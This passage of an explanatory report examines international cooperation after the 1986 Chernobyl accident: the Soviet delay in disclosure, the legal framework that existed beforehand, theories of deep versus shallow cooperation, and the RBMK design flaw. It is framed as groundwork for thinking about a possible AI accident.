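# International cooperation after Chernobyl, and what it suggests about an AI accident

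## What did Chernobyl do to other countries, and what rules existed?

On 26 April 1986, a test went wrong at the Chernobyl civilian nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine, near the present borders with Belarus and Russia. An explosion destroyed the station's fourth reactor, and the fire that followed sent radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government disclosed nothing for nearly three days. Within five months, governments meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna had adopted two treaties, one on warning other states of a nuclear accident and one on helping a state affected by one. Safety reviews, a safety convention and money to close the most dangerous reactors came later. How much these measures changed, and whether a serious accident with advanced AI might push rival governments and companies in a similar direction, depends on what rules existed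 beforehand and what counts as a real change.

### The accident and its fallout

In September 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* put the immediate death toll at 31, all of them plant workers and firefighters. Estimates of the eventual toll vary by source and method. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations bodies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, estimated in 2005 that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the roughly 600,000 most exposed people. Estimates that add up very small doses across the whole of Europe run to tens of thousands. Observation is unlikely to settle the question because, apart from thyroid cancer in people exposed as children, the extra cases are too few to stand out among cancers with other causes. The displacement figures are firmer. Soviet authorities moved about 115,000 people out of the surrounding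 area in 1986, and about 220,000 more had to relocate in later years.

Outside the Soviet Union, the main problem was food contaminated with iodine-131 and caesium-137. Iodine-131 passes quickly from grass to cows to milk and collects in the thyroid gland, but half of it decays every eight days. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about thirty years and stays in soil and crops. A government that learns of an accident early can keep cattle off the grass and children off fresh milk while the iodine is most dangerous, so even a three-day delay increases exposure.

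Governments that knew about the fallout reacted very differently. According to Liberatore's *Learning from Chornobyl?*, Germany and Italy barred children and pregnant women from drinking contaminated fresh milk and blocked the sale of contaminated vegetables. France took no precautionary measures and released little information, and the French media went along with this for around two weeks. Liberatore attributes the difference to how centralised each state was, how strong its nuclear industry and the officials around it were, whose experts the public heard, and how active the environmental movement was. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, activated a rapid alert system for contaminated food, set maximum levels of radioactivity and restricted trade. According to the Los Angeles Times, West European governments estimated their economic losses, mainly from spoiled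 food, at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the Soviet Union declined to pay.

The French case suggests that Soviet secrecy was only part of the problem. A warning from Moscow would have given other governments time to act, but it would not have made them act or tell their own citizens.

### Why reactor safety was a national matter

In 1986 the IAEA had 113 member states and three somewhat conflicting jobs: promoting nuclear energy, checking that civilian nuclear material did not end up in weapons, and advising on safety. It had little power over safety. Its statute allowed it to issue standards for peaceful nuclear activities, but governments were largely free to ignore them. It also sent teams of experts to review operating practice at power plants, if the host country asked. At the time of the accident it was making about three such visits a year, so visiting each of the world's roughly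 390 operating nuclear plants once would have taken about 130 years.

Aircraft and ships had been subject to binding international safety rules for decades, but nuclear power stations had not. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and International Atomic Energy Agency's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), a collection of papers by nuclear lawyers, explains that aircraft and ships enter other countries, which therefore want a say in how safe they are, while a power station stays inside one state's jurisdiction. This reasoning overlooks the radioactive material that a power station can release across borders, and it became hard to defend after Chernobyl.

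Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden signed an agreement with the IAEA in October 1963 to help one another in a radiation emergency, and it took effect the following year. It remained the only regional agreement of its kind. In the mid-1960s the IAEA worked on a draft agreement that would have extended emergency assistance to many more states, but its governing board concluded in 1967 that agreement could not be reached.

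Interest revived after 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had until then played only a minor part in emergency planning, as it and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency acknowledge. After the accident, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed a convention on safety cooperation and emergency help, and a group of experts met in the summer of 1982 to consider the options. Member states accepted that a binding treaty would be useful but expected it to take a long time to negotiate, so they settled for advisory guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1984 and 1985. No general treaty emerged in the seven years between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The American accident released little radiation and harmed no neighbouring state, which may be why the pressure for a treaty faded.

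### What a government owed its neighbours

General international law placed some limits on pollution that crosses a border. States had long accepted a loose principle of good neighbourliness, under which a government should not use its territory in ways that seriously damage another's. The case usually cited is Trail Smelter, in which sulphur fumes from a metal smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the border in the American state of Washington. Canada and the United States agreed to put the dispute to a tribunal, which ruled in 1941 that no state may let its territory become a source of fumes that seriously injure another, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury.

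The principle is broad enough to cover a reactor, but it is of little use on the first night of an accident because it does not specify whom an official should telephone, how soon, or at what level of radiation. It concerns responsibility for harm, which a tribunal considers years later if both governments consent to appear before it.

The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution came somewhat closer. European and North American states negotiated it mainly because of acid rain, and the Soviet Union had joined. Its members promised to limit air pollution as far as possible, to exchange information and to consult one another about pollution that crosses borders. Radioactive dust arguably counted as air pollution under its terms. But the convention dealt with steady emissions from chimneys and contained no procedure for an emergency. It also set no rule on liability for damage,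 as a footnote to the text confirmed.

In April 1986, the Soviet government had a general duty not to harm its neighbours, and recent guidelines advised it to warn them. But it had signed no treaty that specified when and how it must warn them.

### Telling deep cooperation from shallow

The earlier rules were so thin that almost any treaty looks like progress, so the number of treaties is a poor measure of what the accident achieved. How often states obey them is not much better. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, explain the problem with an imaginary school board member who has cut the music budget. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that kept its funding, hears few wrong notes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has not considered that her orchestras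 may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what to promise, and they rarely spend years negotiating promises they expect to break, so a good record of compliance may only show that the promises were easy to keep.

The argument was aimed at scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states mostly keep their agreements without any threat of punishment. They attributed lapses to vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and recommended consultation, technical help and openness as the remedy. Downs and colleagues accept that states mostly comply but dispute what these scholars infer from it. They think the important measure is the depth of cooperation, meaning how far an agreement changes what states would otherwise have done. Since nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, they suggest using either the situation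 on the day of signing or the trend in the years before it as a rough substitute.

By this measure, some celebrated agreements look modest. SALT II, the American-Soviet arms treaty of 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, which was close to what both sides had planned. Most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that required them. Calling the protocol modest fits its original version better than the stricter amendments that followed. A shallow agreement can deepen, so it is worth reassessing some years after it is signed.

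The measure is hard to apply when a state is already changing. The START treaty of 1991 cut the nuclear warheads it covered by about 40 percent, yet Downs and colleagues hesitate to call it deep, because they would have to compare it with what a Soviet state about to disappear would otherwise have done. Chernobyl presents much the same problem. By the time of the accident in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union for a year and was already revising its policies for reasons unrelated to reactors, so it is hard to know what he would have done had the test at Chernobyl gone well.

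### Racing and the reasons for it

On this account, shallow agreements are common because deep ones tempt the parties to cheat. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking the bargain, whatever the other does, but if both break it, both end up worse off than if they had kept it. Downs and colleagues give an invented example in which two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to lower them. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures are specific to the example, but the link between deeper agreements and stronger enforcement is more general.

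With a dangerous technology, the problem takes the form of a race, in which governments or companies develop it faster than they would choose to if their rivals were not doing the same. If the rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma, good intentions will not stop the race, and each side needs to know that the other would lose more by cheating than it would gain.

The two sides may instead be in an assurance game, where each prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same, and races only out of fear that the other will not. Cooperation then depends mostly on confidence in the other side, rather than on punishment as in a prisoner's dilemma, and reliable information about the other side can be enough to sustain it. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two situations apart, because a government builds the same missiles whether it is afraid or seeking an advantage.

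An accident might turn the first situation into the second by persuading both sides that haste is more dangerous to themselves than they had thought. Each side would also have to believe that its rival had reached the same conclusion, and it would be hard for one event to achieve all of this. *Nuclear Learning in Pakistan since 1998* (Salik, 2015) reviews research on how states come to terms with nuclear weapons and notes cases in which two rivals drew opposite lessons from the same episode.

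### Changing the means or changing the aims

This research goes back largely to the political scientist Joseph Nye. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, Nye (1987) looked at five parts of the superpowers' nuclear relationship, including the spread of weapons to other states and the stability of the arms race, and found that the two governments had learned more in some than in others. In Salik's summary, Nye distinguished simple learning, in which a state changes its means but not its goals, from complex learning, in which it reaches a new understanding of cause and effect that can lead it to rethink its goals. Haas (1991), in *When Knowledge Is Power*, makes nearly the same distinction for international organisations, but calls the lesser change adaptation and only the greater one learning.

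In discussing Chernobyl, this report distinguishes procedural lessons from revaluations. A procedural lesson changes how a state pursues an activity but not its aims, as when it sets up an accident hotline or invites inspectors. A revaluation changes the aims, as when a government decides to give up nuclear power or concludes that an arms race has become too dangerous to continue.

Salik warns that telling the two apart is a matter of judgement in most practical cases, and that states sometimes learn the wrong thing. One of Nye's examples is the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who decided after the failed American-backed landing in Cuba in 1961 that President Kennedy was weak, and went on to provoke the Berlin and Cuban missile crises. The size of a practical change also does not show whether aims have changed. A strict inspection system might close dozens of reactors without changing anyone's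 aims, while a leader's new aims may have no effect if the army or the rival power does not share them.

### Four tests

Four questions bring these ideas to bear on the measures that followed Chernobyl:

- Does the measure change what states would have done anyway? This is the test of depth, and the one that most often rests on an estimate.
- Who decides when it applies? A duty to report is weaker if the government that had the accident also judges whether the accident was serious enough to report.
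- Can others check? Chayes and Chayes expect the likelihood of discovery to deter cheating by itself. The naval arms treaty of the 1920s suggests that this is too hopeful: the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics held back its response to those it knew about or suspected.
- Does it reach military activity? The sharpest rivalry of 1986 was over weapons, and a rule confined to civilian power stations is poor evidence of restraint between rivals.

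The IAEA's safety standards just before the accident would have done badly on all four. Governments applied them as they saw fit, outside experts came only when invited, and the IAEA had a mandate to write standards only for peaceful uses.

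## Why did the Soviet government stay silent?

The Soviet government first admitted the accident on the evening of Monday 28 April 1986. Bad information from the plant explains roughly the first thirty hours of silence. After that, the leadership knew that the accident was serious and that other countries would probably detect it. When it did speak publicly, it left out most of what it knew. The evidence comes largely from secret Communist Party papers. Many appear in English in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

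### The first reports reach Moscow

The reactor exploded at 1.23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April. The plant's managers insisted that the reactor was intact and that water tanks had blown up, and their radiation meters could not register the true levels. *Władze Związku Sowieckiego wobec katastrofy czarnobylskiej* (Dworaczek, 2020), a Polish study of how the Soviet leadership handled the first fortnight, traces how these errors reached Moscow.

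In *On the Accident at V. I. Lenin Chernobyl NPP*, the plant's director, Bryukhanov (1986), reported radiation of up to 1,000 microroentgens a second, or 3.6 roentgens an hour, beside the damaged building. A dose of several hundred roentgens in a short time can kill. Bryukhanov described the situation in Pripyat, the town of about 45,000 people next to the plant, as normal. In *About the Explosion at Chernobyl NPP*, the head of the Kyiv KGB, Bykhov (1986), sent Moscow a much lower figure for the plant's grounds, 20 to 25 microroentgens a second. A deputy energy minister, Makukhin, told the party's Central Committee that staff were cooling the reactor core and that health officials saw no need to evacuate anyone.

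Prime Minister Nikolai Ryzhkov heard of the accident at about 6 a.m. and phoned Gorbachev, who called a meeting of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, for Monday. Before noon Ryzhkov appointed a commission of officials and scientists under Boris Shcherbina, a deputy premier. Several of its members flew over the reactor that day and saw the destruction, and the commander of the army's chemical troops drove onto the site to measure the radiation. Meanwhile, according to the Ukrainian Institute of National Memory's *O que o governo soviético (não) escondeu sobre Chernobyl*, the Kyiv KGB told Moscow that it was acting to prevent leaks and "alarmist" rumours.

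Shcherbina's commission reported the true situation to Moscow at about 7 a.m. on Sunday. Shcherbina decided, on the advice of civil defence officers, to evacuate Pripyat that afternoon, and Ryzhkov approved. Ryzhkov had already agreed to assemble 1,200 buses and 240 lorries, which had driven towards the town overnight. They took away more than 44,000 people within a few hours, about 36 hours after the explosion.

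Early that afternoon the Central Committee received a report from Yuri Izrael, who ran the state weather and environment service. He said heavy air contamination was spreading in every direction and predicted that foreign countries would detect it. The government still did not warn them, and the Politburo did not meet until the next day.

### What the Politburo knew on 28 April

On Monday, monitors in Sweden, Finland and Norway picked up the fallout. Swedish officials at first suspected their own nuclear plant at Forsmark and evacuated about 600 workers, according to RFE/RL's *A Radioactive Emergency Alarm Has Come From Denmark*. They ruled Forsmark out, and Swedish diplomats then asked Moscow for an explanation but got none. A Polish deputy premier reached Ryzhkov by telephone that evening. Ryzhkov confirmed that there had been an accident at a nuclear plant but would not, or could not,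 say more.

The National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986) records that day's Politburo discussion almost word for word. Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary responsible for energy, told his colleagues that the reactor was lost, that one worker was dead and another missing, and that 130 people had radiation poisoning. He put the radiation near the reactor at 1,000 roentgens. If he meant roentgens an hour, that was nearly 280 times the director's figure of two days earlier, though the two readings probably came from different spots. He thought the cloud had spread 60 kilometres. Ryzhkov added that the day before it had reached Vilnius, the capital of Soviet Lithuania, nearly 500 kilometres away.

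Gorbachev then turned to publicity and said, "We should issue a statement quickly, we must not delay." Several members agreed. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, remarked that the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, wanted wording that would not cause "excessive anxiety or panic", and suggested sending special information to the allies that bought Soviet reactors. Gorbachev replied that the Soviet public should come first. In the excerpts of the record that are public, nobody argued for silence or discussed what people should do about milk, iodine or staying indoors, though someone may have done so in a part that remains closed.

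Voice of America, the American government's radio station, drafted an editorial asserting that Moscow had spoken up only after Sweden and others enquired (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, *Nuclear Accident*, 1986). Nobody mentions Sweden in the published excerpts, but Dobrynin's remark suggests that the expectation of discovery played a part.

The statement that followed reported in a few sentences that an accident had damaged one of the reactors at Chernobyl, that the authorities were dealing with the consequences and helping those affected, and that a commission was at work. Soviet television read it as the twenty-first item on the evening news, and one Ukrainian newspaper printed it between football results and a report on a chess tournament. TASS, the state news agency, also put out a dispatch on nuclear accidents in America, as the New York Times noted in *Soviet Announces Nuclear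 Accident at Electric Plant*. Even so, *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident* (Christensen, 1986), a news agency report from Moscow, called the admission unprecedented.

### Different messages for different readers

By Tuesday morning the leaders had a fuller account. Dolgikh now called the situation "catastrophic" and the reactor "practically destroyed", according to the diary of Vorotnikov, a Politburo member (*April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes*, 1986). The Politburo put Ryzhkov in charge of an Operational Group to run the response. At its first meeting, the group approved separate texts for the Soviet press, capitalist governments and socialist governments (National Security Archive, *Protocol #1*, 1986).

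| | What leaders heard, 28–29 April | Soviet public, 28 April | Soviet public, 29 April | Foreign governments, 29 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Practically destroyed | Damaged | Building partly destroyed, some radioactive leakage | Building partly destroyed, reactor damaged, some leakage |
| Deaths | One dead, one missing | No mention | Two | No mention |
| Evacuation | Most of Pripyat's population | No mention | The plant's settlement and three other places | Partial, near the plant |
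| Spread | As far as Vilnius | No mention | No mention; radiation near the plant "stabilised" | West, north and south, somewhat above permitted levels |
| Precautions | None in the published records | None | None | No special measures needed |

The cable to socialist leaders is in the National Security Archive's *Чернобыльская катастрофа в документах Политбюро ЦК КПСС* (1986), a set of Politburo papers in Russian. Ambassadors were to explain that the United States and several West European governments would receive similar information, and to promise "friends" more information if they needed it. The two blocs therefore started with much the same facts. On 5 May, party officials widened the gap by deciding to brief ambassadors from socialist countries systematically, and those from capitalist and developing countries only from time to time.

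Soviet citizens fared worse than either group. Their government told foreigners that contamination was spreading and exceeded permitted levels, but did not tell its own people. This fits Gromyko's worry about panic better than it fits a policy aimed mainly at keeping secrets from the West, under which foreigners should have been told less than Soviet citizens. Some allied governments were just as guarded with their own citizens. In Bulgaria, the state news agency, BTA, carried its fullest early coverage of the cloud in a confidential bulletin for perhaps a few hundred readers.

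Western embassies had little information. In cables in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Nuclear Accident* (1986), American diplomats in Moscow complained on 29 April that they were relying mostly on Western radio and could find no official willing to discuss the accident. The Swedish ambassador had submitted a long list of technical questions and received no reply. One news agency was circulating a claim of more than 2,000 deaths. The Soviet government had withheld so much that few people abroad believed its official figure of two, which was correct for the first day. American intelligence analysts thought that figure "preposterous", as the National Security Archive notes.

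On 30 April, Moscow told Western governments that emissions were falling and that it needed no help. At home it announced that 197 people had gone to hospital, that 49 of them had already left, and that farms and factories were working normally, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit 197 Injuries, Claim Crisis Is Controlled*.

### From May Day to Gorbachev's address

The May Day parades went ahead, including in Kyiv, a city of more than two million people about 130 kilometres from the plant. Children marched, although the leadership knew that radiation was above permitted levels. Twenty years later, Gorbachev conceded that he should have cancelled the parades and said they had gone ahead because of fear of panic. Also on 1 May, the Operational Group arranged for Soviet journalists to visit the area and report that life there was going on much as before.

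These efforts to keep people calm seem to have had the opposite effect. Vladimir Gubarev, the science editor of the party newspaper *Pravda*, spent 4 to 9 May in the area and sent the Central Committee a blunt memorandum, which is among the Russian papers from the National Security Archive. He blamed the panic in Kyiv chiefly on the lack of information, above all about radiation in the city. No Ukrainian leader had gone on television to say a few simple words. Residents learned that officials were sending their own children away, and a thousand people queued at the ticket office in the Ukrainian party headquarters.

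Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, had asked to visit, and Soviet leaders saw some advantage in letting him come. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze argued that Blix was "objective" and that inviting him would make it easier to refuse experts from individual countries. Blix visited the Soviet Union from 5 to 9 May, on a programme the Operational Group had approved. He pressed to see the site and got a short helicopter flight. At a press conference on 9 May, he and his colleagues played down the radiation and described normal life in the contaminated area. Dworaczek regards this as a propaganda success for Moscow, and points out that the IAEA existed partly to promote nuclear power and received a large Soviet contribution.

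Blix did, however, get the Soviet government to agree to supply daily radiation readings from seven stations. National nuclear authorities would receive the readings but the public would not, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Gaining Control at Chernobyl, Panel Says* reported. The government also promised the IAEA's members a detailed report on the accident.

Gorbachev did not speak publicly about Chernobyl until 14 May, when he gave a televised address that lasted 25 minutes, according to Time's *Soviet Union Gorbachev Goes on the Offensive*. He offered condolences, thanked foreign doctors, extended a pause in Soviet nuclear tests and called for a larger role for the IAEA. He also claimed that the government had released details as quickly as it learned them, and called Western coverage "a mountain of lies", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Says the ‘Worst Is Over,’ Blasts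 West ‘Lies’*. His complaint had some merit regarding the reports of thousands of deaths, but the Politburo's own records contradict his claim of prompt disclosure.

Gorbachev put the casualties at nine dead and 299 in hospital. Two days earlier, the Operational Group had counted 10,198 people in hospital for examination or treatment, 345 of them with symptoms of radiation sickness. His figure of 299 is close to the 345, so he probably left out the thousands under observation. Dworaczek suggests that he waited until he knew more, and perhaps also until he saw that candour might suit glasnost, his policy of greater openness.

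### Ignorance, concealment or distorted reports

Shcherbina gave the official explanation in Vienna that September. The Los Angeles Times reported that he blamed the delay on a failure to understand the scale of the accident and to realise that contamination would cross Soviet borders. That is a fair account of Saturday but not of Sunday, because his own commission had corrected the early reports by breakfast that day, and by the afternoon Izrael was predicting that the contamination would be detected abroad.

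Some of the uncertainty was real. On Monday the armed forces' chief of staff told the Politburo that the cloud was moving south and west, although instruments to the north-west were already detecting it, and on Tuesday the Operational Group was still ordering Izrael to produce "clear and reliable" figures. But the government did not need an accurate map to send a first warning. Its Monday evening statement contained no measurements, and the government could have sent the same few sentences to other capitals on Sunday.

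Dworaczek thinks that misleading reports from the plant were the main reason for the slow response, and that secrecy, the usual explanation, is only part of the truth. The evidence that reports on Saturday were misleading is strong, but it does not prove that the managers lied, since a meter that stops at the top of its scale will mislead an honest person too. Gubarev was harsher, telling the Central Committee that radiation levels in Pripyat were clear within an hour, and that under rules about 25 years old local leaders should have ordered the evacuation themselves, but nobody would take responsibility. He had arrived eight days after the explosion, so his account of that night is second-hand. Geist's *Political Fallout* (2017), a study of the emergency response, lends it some support. Civil defence officials urged the authorities to inform people and move them to safety, while the party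 and the KGB worried about the accident's threat to other interests. On this view, some officials had a good idea of the danger but could not act on it.

Concealment best explains the government's conduct from Monday evening onwards. Leaders who had heard the word "catastrophic" on Tuesday morning approved a public statement that conditions had stabilised. They seem to have acted mainly out of fear of panic. Dworaczek suggests that the nuclear industry, which had hidden earlier mishaps, may also have had its own reasons for keeping people uninformed.

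The silence is hardest to explain between Sunday morning and Monday evening. No known document shows anyone deciding not to warn neighbouring countries, and many of the relevant Politburo and government minutes remain closed. Gorbachev or Ryzhkov may have chosen to wait, or there may have been no decision at all, because officials in such a centralised system would not announce a disaster before the Politburo had met. Either way, foreign governments received no warning during the hours when it would have been most useful.

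### What the delay cost

The silence first harmed Pripyat's residents, many of them children, who spent about 36 hours in the town while radiation rose. By the director's figures, the level was at most 50 milliroentgens an hour early on Saturday. It had reached 230 by Monday.

Iodine tablets would have helped many more people. They fill the thyroid gland with harmless iodine so that it absorbs less radioactive iodine, and they work best when taken before exposure or within a few hours of it. According to Dworaczek, the Soviet authorities gave out iodine early only in Pripyat and in Bryansk, a Russian city where civil defence officials acted on their own initiative. The Operational Group did not order production of a liquid form until 7 May, and then only for possible use. By then, more than half of the iodine-131 released on the first day had decayed.

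Food controls were also late or incomplete. None of the public statements of 28 to 30 April mentioned milk. On 8 May the Politburo considered a report from the agriculture chief that nearly all the milk in the Gomel region of Belarus, and in ten districts of northern Ukraine, was unfit to drink fresh. He warned that it could seriously harm children's thyroids, and proposed turning it into butter and cheese, or drying the skimmed milk and storing it for a month. Dworaczek doubts that this was safe, and notes that the Operational Group stopped deliveries of food from the contaminated areas to Moscow. Storage was a sound way to deal with iodine-131, since less than a tenth remains after a month, but it does almost nothing to reduce caesium-137.

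A Soviet prosecutor later estimated that 1.5 million people, including 160,000 children under seven, had been living in the area with the heaviest iodine contamination. About 17 percent of the children received thyroid doses above 100 rem. Such a dose raises the risk of cancer considerably, but Alla Yaroshinskaya, the journalist who copied the Operational Group's minutes, is wrong to write in the National Security Archive collection that it guarantees cancer. Between 1991 and 2015, doctors diagnosed about 16,000 thyroid cancers in people who had been under 18 at the time of the accident. Some of these would have occurred anyway. Giving people iodine earlier and promptly banning fresh milk would almost certainly have prevented some of the others, but any estimate of how many would be a guess.

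Other Soviet republics were no better informed. The cloud had reached Lithuania by 27 April. Scientists there concluded that radioactivity in milk and honey was dangerous to health, but their report was dated 23 May, according to the Wilson Center's *Preliminary Report on Radiation Levels in Lithuania Following the Chernobyl Accident* (1986).

Poland acted faster, using its own measurements. According to the American embassy in Warsaw, by 30 April the government was withdrawing milk from cows on fresh pasture and giving iodine to children. The programme eventually reached 18.5 million people, 10.5 million of them children. Dworaczek credits it with reducing later thyroid disease, but he relies on an interview and an online article, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A call from Moscow on Sunday afternoon, when Izrael's report arrived, would have given the Polish government about one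 more day's notice, and some children would have received iodine before the worst of the exposure.

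## How far did Soviet openness go?

In August 1986 the Soviet government kept its promise to Blix and explained the accident to the IAEA's members, in more detail than foreign experts had expected. But it did not tell them plainly about a fault in the control rods that could make it dangerous to press the shutdown button. Soviet engineers had known of the fault since 1983. Soviet citizens had to wait until about 1989 for maps of the contamination around them.

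### The Vienna meeting

The meeting ran from 25 to 29 August. Valery Legasov led a delegation of 28 specialists, according to Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986). His institute, the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, had given scientific advice on the reactor. More than 500 experts from 62 countries came to hear the delegation. They filled two rooms, and those in one of the rooms watched on closed-circuit television, according to Gittus (1986), a British delegate, in *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident*.

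The visitors left impressed. The head of the American delegation said they had "heard more than we probably expected", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Another Chernobyl ‘Not Possible,’ Soviets Assert*. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel that advises the IAEA's director general, wrote up the results in a week. Its report, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1, praised a "frank and open presentation".

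Much of the praise was deserved. The Soviet experts supplied a timeline accurate to the second, the positions of the control rods, and the distribution of power in the core. They admitted that the reactor's power could rise uncontrollably when its cooling water boiled, and that the designers had not guarded against staff switching off safety systems. Legasov volunteered that staff had told Moscow the reactor was under control when it had already been destroyed.

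The experts in Vienna also accepted claims they could not check. They all agreed that the emergency response had been superb and that the authorities had handed out iodine tablets quickly, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite revealing Chernobyl hearings, nagging questions remain*. In fact, few Soviet citizens outside Pripyat had received iodine early.

The Soviet report, *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (Abagyan, Asmolov and colleagues, 1986), listed six dangerous violations by the plant's staff and concluded that the prime cause was "an extremely improbable combination of violations of instructions and operating rules". The design had made the consequences worse, but by this account it would have done no harm if the staff had operated the reactor competently.

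This explanation was convenient for nearly everyone present. If reckless staff had wrecked an unusual reactor, the Soviet Union could keep its other reactors running and Western countries would have little to change in theirs. Legasov told the closing session that a similar accident was "not possible anywhere in the world". Harold Denton, a senior American regulator, told reporters that he saw little relevance to American systems. INSAG later acknowledged that it had found the Soviet account plausible and had not tried to develop alternatives.

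### Why the shutdown button could raise power

The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type that uses graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry away the heat. Nearly 1,700 vertical tubes run through a large stack of graphite, each holding uranium fuel with water flowing past it. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The graphite slows these neutrons, which makes them much more likely to split uranium atoms. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, slide in and out of separate channels to hold the reaction steady.

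In most Western power reactors, water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, so the reaction weakens if the water boils away. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons, and water mainly affects the reaction by absorbing some of them. When the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, so power rises and more water boils. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, and the void coefficient measures how much the reaction speeds up or slows down as they form. A positive coefficient means the reaction speeds up.

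Steam had a very large effect on the reaction. A small share of neutrons emerges with a delay after atoms split, which gives operators and machines time to react. If a disturbance strengthens the reaction by more than that share, power can multiply in a fraction of a second. INSAG's revised report, INSAG-7, published by the IAEA as *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), includes calculations made after the accident. According to these, turning all the water in an RBMK to steam would have strengthened the reaction by four to five times that share once the reactor had run long enough to hold a normal mix of old and new fuel. The design documents had given the void coefficient, which measures this effect, as negative, meaning that steam would weaken the reaction. It became positive partly because the designers, to save money, let operators burn the fuel for longer and remove neutron absorbers fixed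 in the core.

At normal power another effect kept the reactor stable, because hotter fuel captures more neutrons. Below about a fifth of full power this was no longer enough. The test on 26 April was planned for 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat, out of a maximum of 3,200. Power fell to 30 megawatts during the preparations, and the operators could bring it back only to 200. Xenon, a neutron-absorbing by-product of the reaction, was building up in the core, and they had to withdraw nearly all the control rods to keep the reactor going. About half a minute before the test began, the rods still in the core were equivalent to only six to eight fully effective ones, below the minimum of 15.

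The last part of the problem was the design of the rods. Below the absorbing section of most of them hung a length of graphite, often called a tip although it was about 4.5 metres long in a core 7 metres high. Its job was to keep water, which would have wasted neutrons, out of the channel when the rod was up. With the rod fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. On the explanation that most analysts now accept, this is what followed:

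1. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency button, AZ-5, and nearly all the rods started down together.
2. The graphite moved into the bottom of the core and pushed the water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up.
3. The absorbing sections had reached only the top edge of the core, where they did little. Full insertion took 18 seconds.
4. The extra heat at the bottom boiled more water, and the positive void coefficient drove power higher still.
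5. The fuel broke up, tubes burst, and steam pressure threw off the reactor's lid. By the Soviet estimate, this happened about six seconds after the operator pressed the button.

The initial effect of the emergency shutdown button depended on how many control rods were already in the core. According to a Soviet commission whose 1991 report the IAEA printed as an annex to INSAG-7, the button would have cut the reaction sharply if the equivalent of 30 rods had been in the core. With the equivalent of seven, it strengthened the reaction for the first eight seconds.

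Some doubt remains about what started the surge. Four of the eight cooling pumps were slowing down as part of the test, which would have produced more steam, and the Soviet report in Vienna described a rise in power before anyone pressed the shutdown button. Nikolai Steinberg, who chaired the 1991 commission, told Nuclear Engineering International that there was no alarm beforehand, and that the operator pressed the button because the test was over. INSAG more cautiously called the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor". It added that the exact trigger hardly mattered, because a shutdown system that could cause a surge should never have been in use.

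### Warnings from other reactors

Staff at other plants had run into these problems before. In November 1975 an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, released radioactive material. The official cause was a badly made fuel channel. But a commission of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the Soviet nuclear weapons complex and had designed the reactor, evidently suspected the design. In 1976 it recommended work on a faster shutdown system. That system did not arrive until after 1986, and nobody told the staff of other RBMKs what had really happened. In September 1982 fuel failed in Chernobyl's first reactor, and the investigation established neither the cause nor who was responsible.

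The clearest warning came at the end of 1983. Engineers starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and the fourth reactor at Chernobyl found that lowering fully withdrawn control rods into the core could briefly strengthen the reaction. The chief designer informed the other plants and proposed a limit on how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but the limit never came into force. INSAG reported a widespread view that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

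Steinberg thinks the reasons were mainly economic. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear power so that it could export more oil and gas. It could easily make the parts for an RBMK, but not enough of the heavy steel vessels that its other main type of reactor required. Secrecy then made the danger worse. Operators at Chernobyl had learned to think of the minimum number of rods as a way to keep power even across the core. They did not know that going below it could stop the emergency shutdown from working, and no instrument in the control room displayed the number.

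### What the Politburo heard in July

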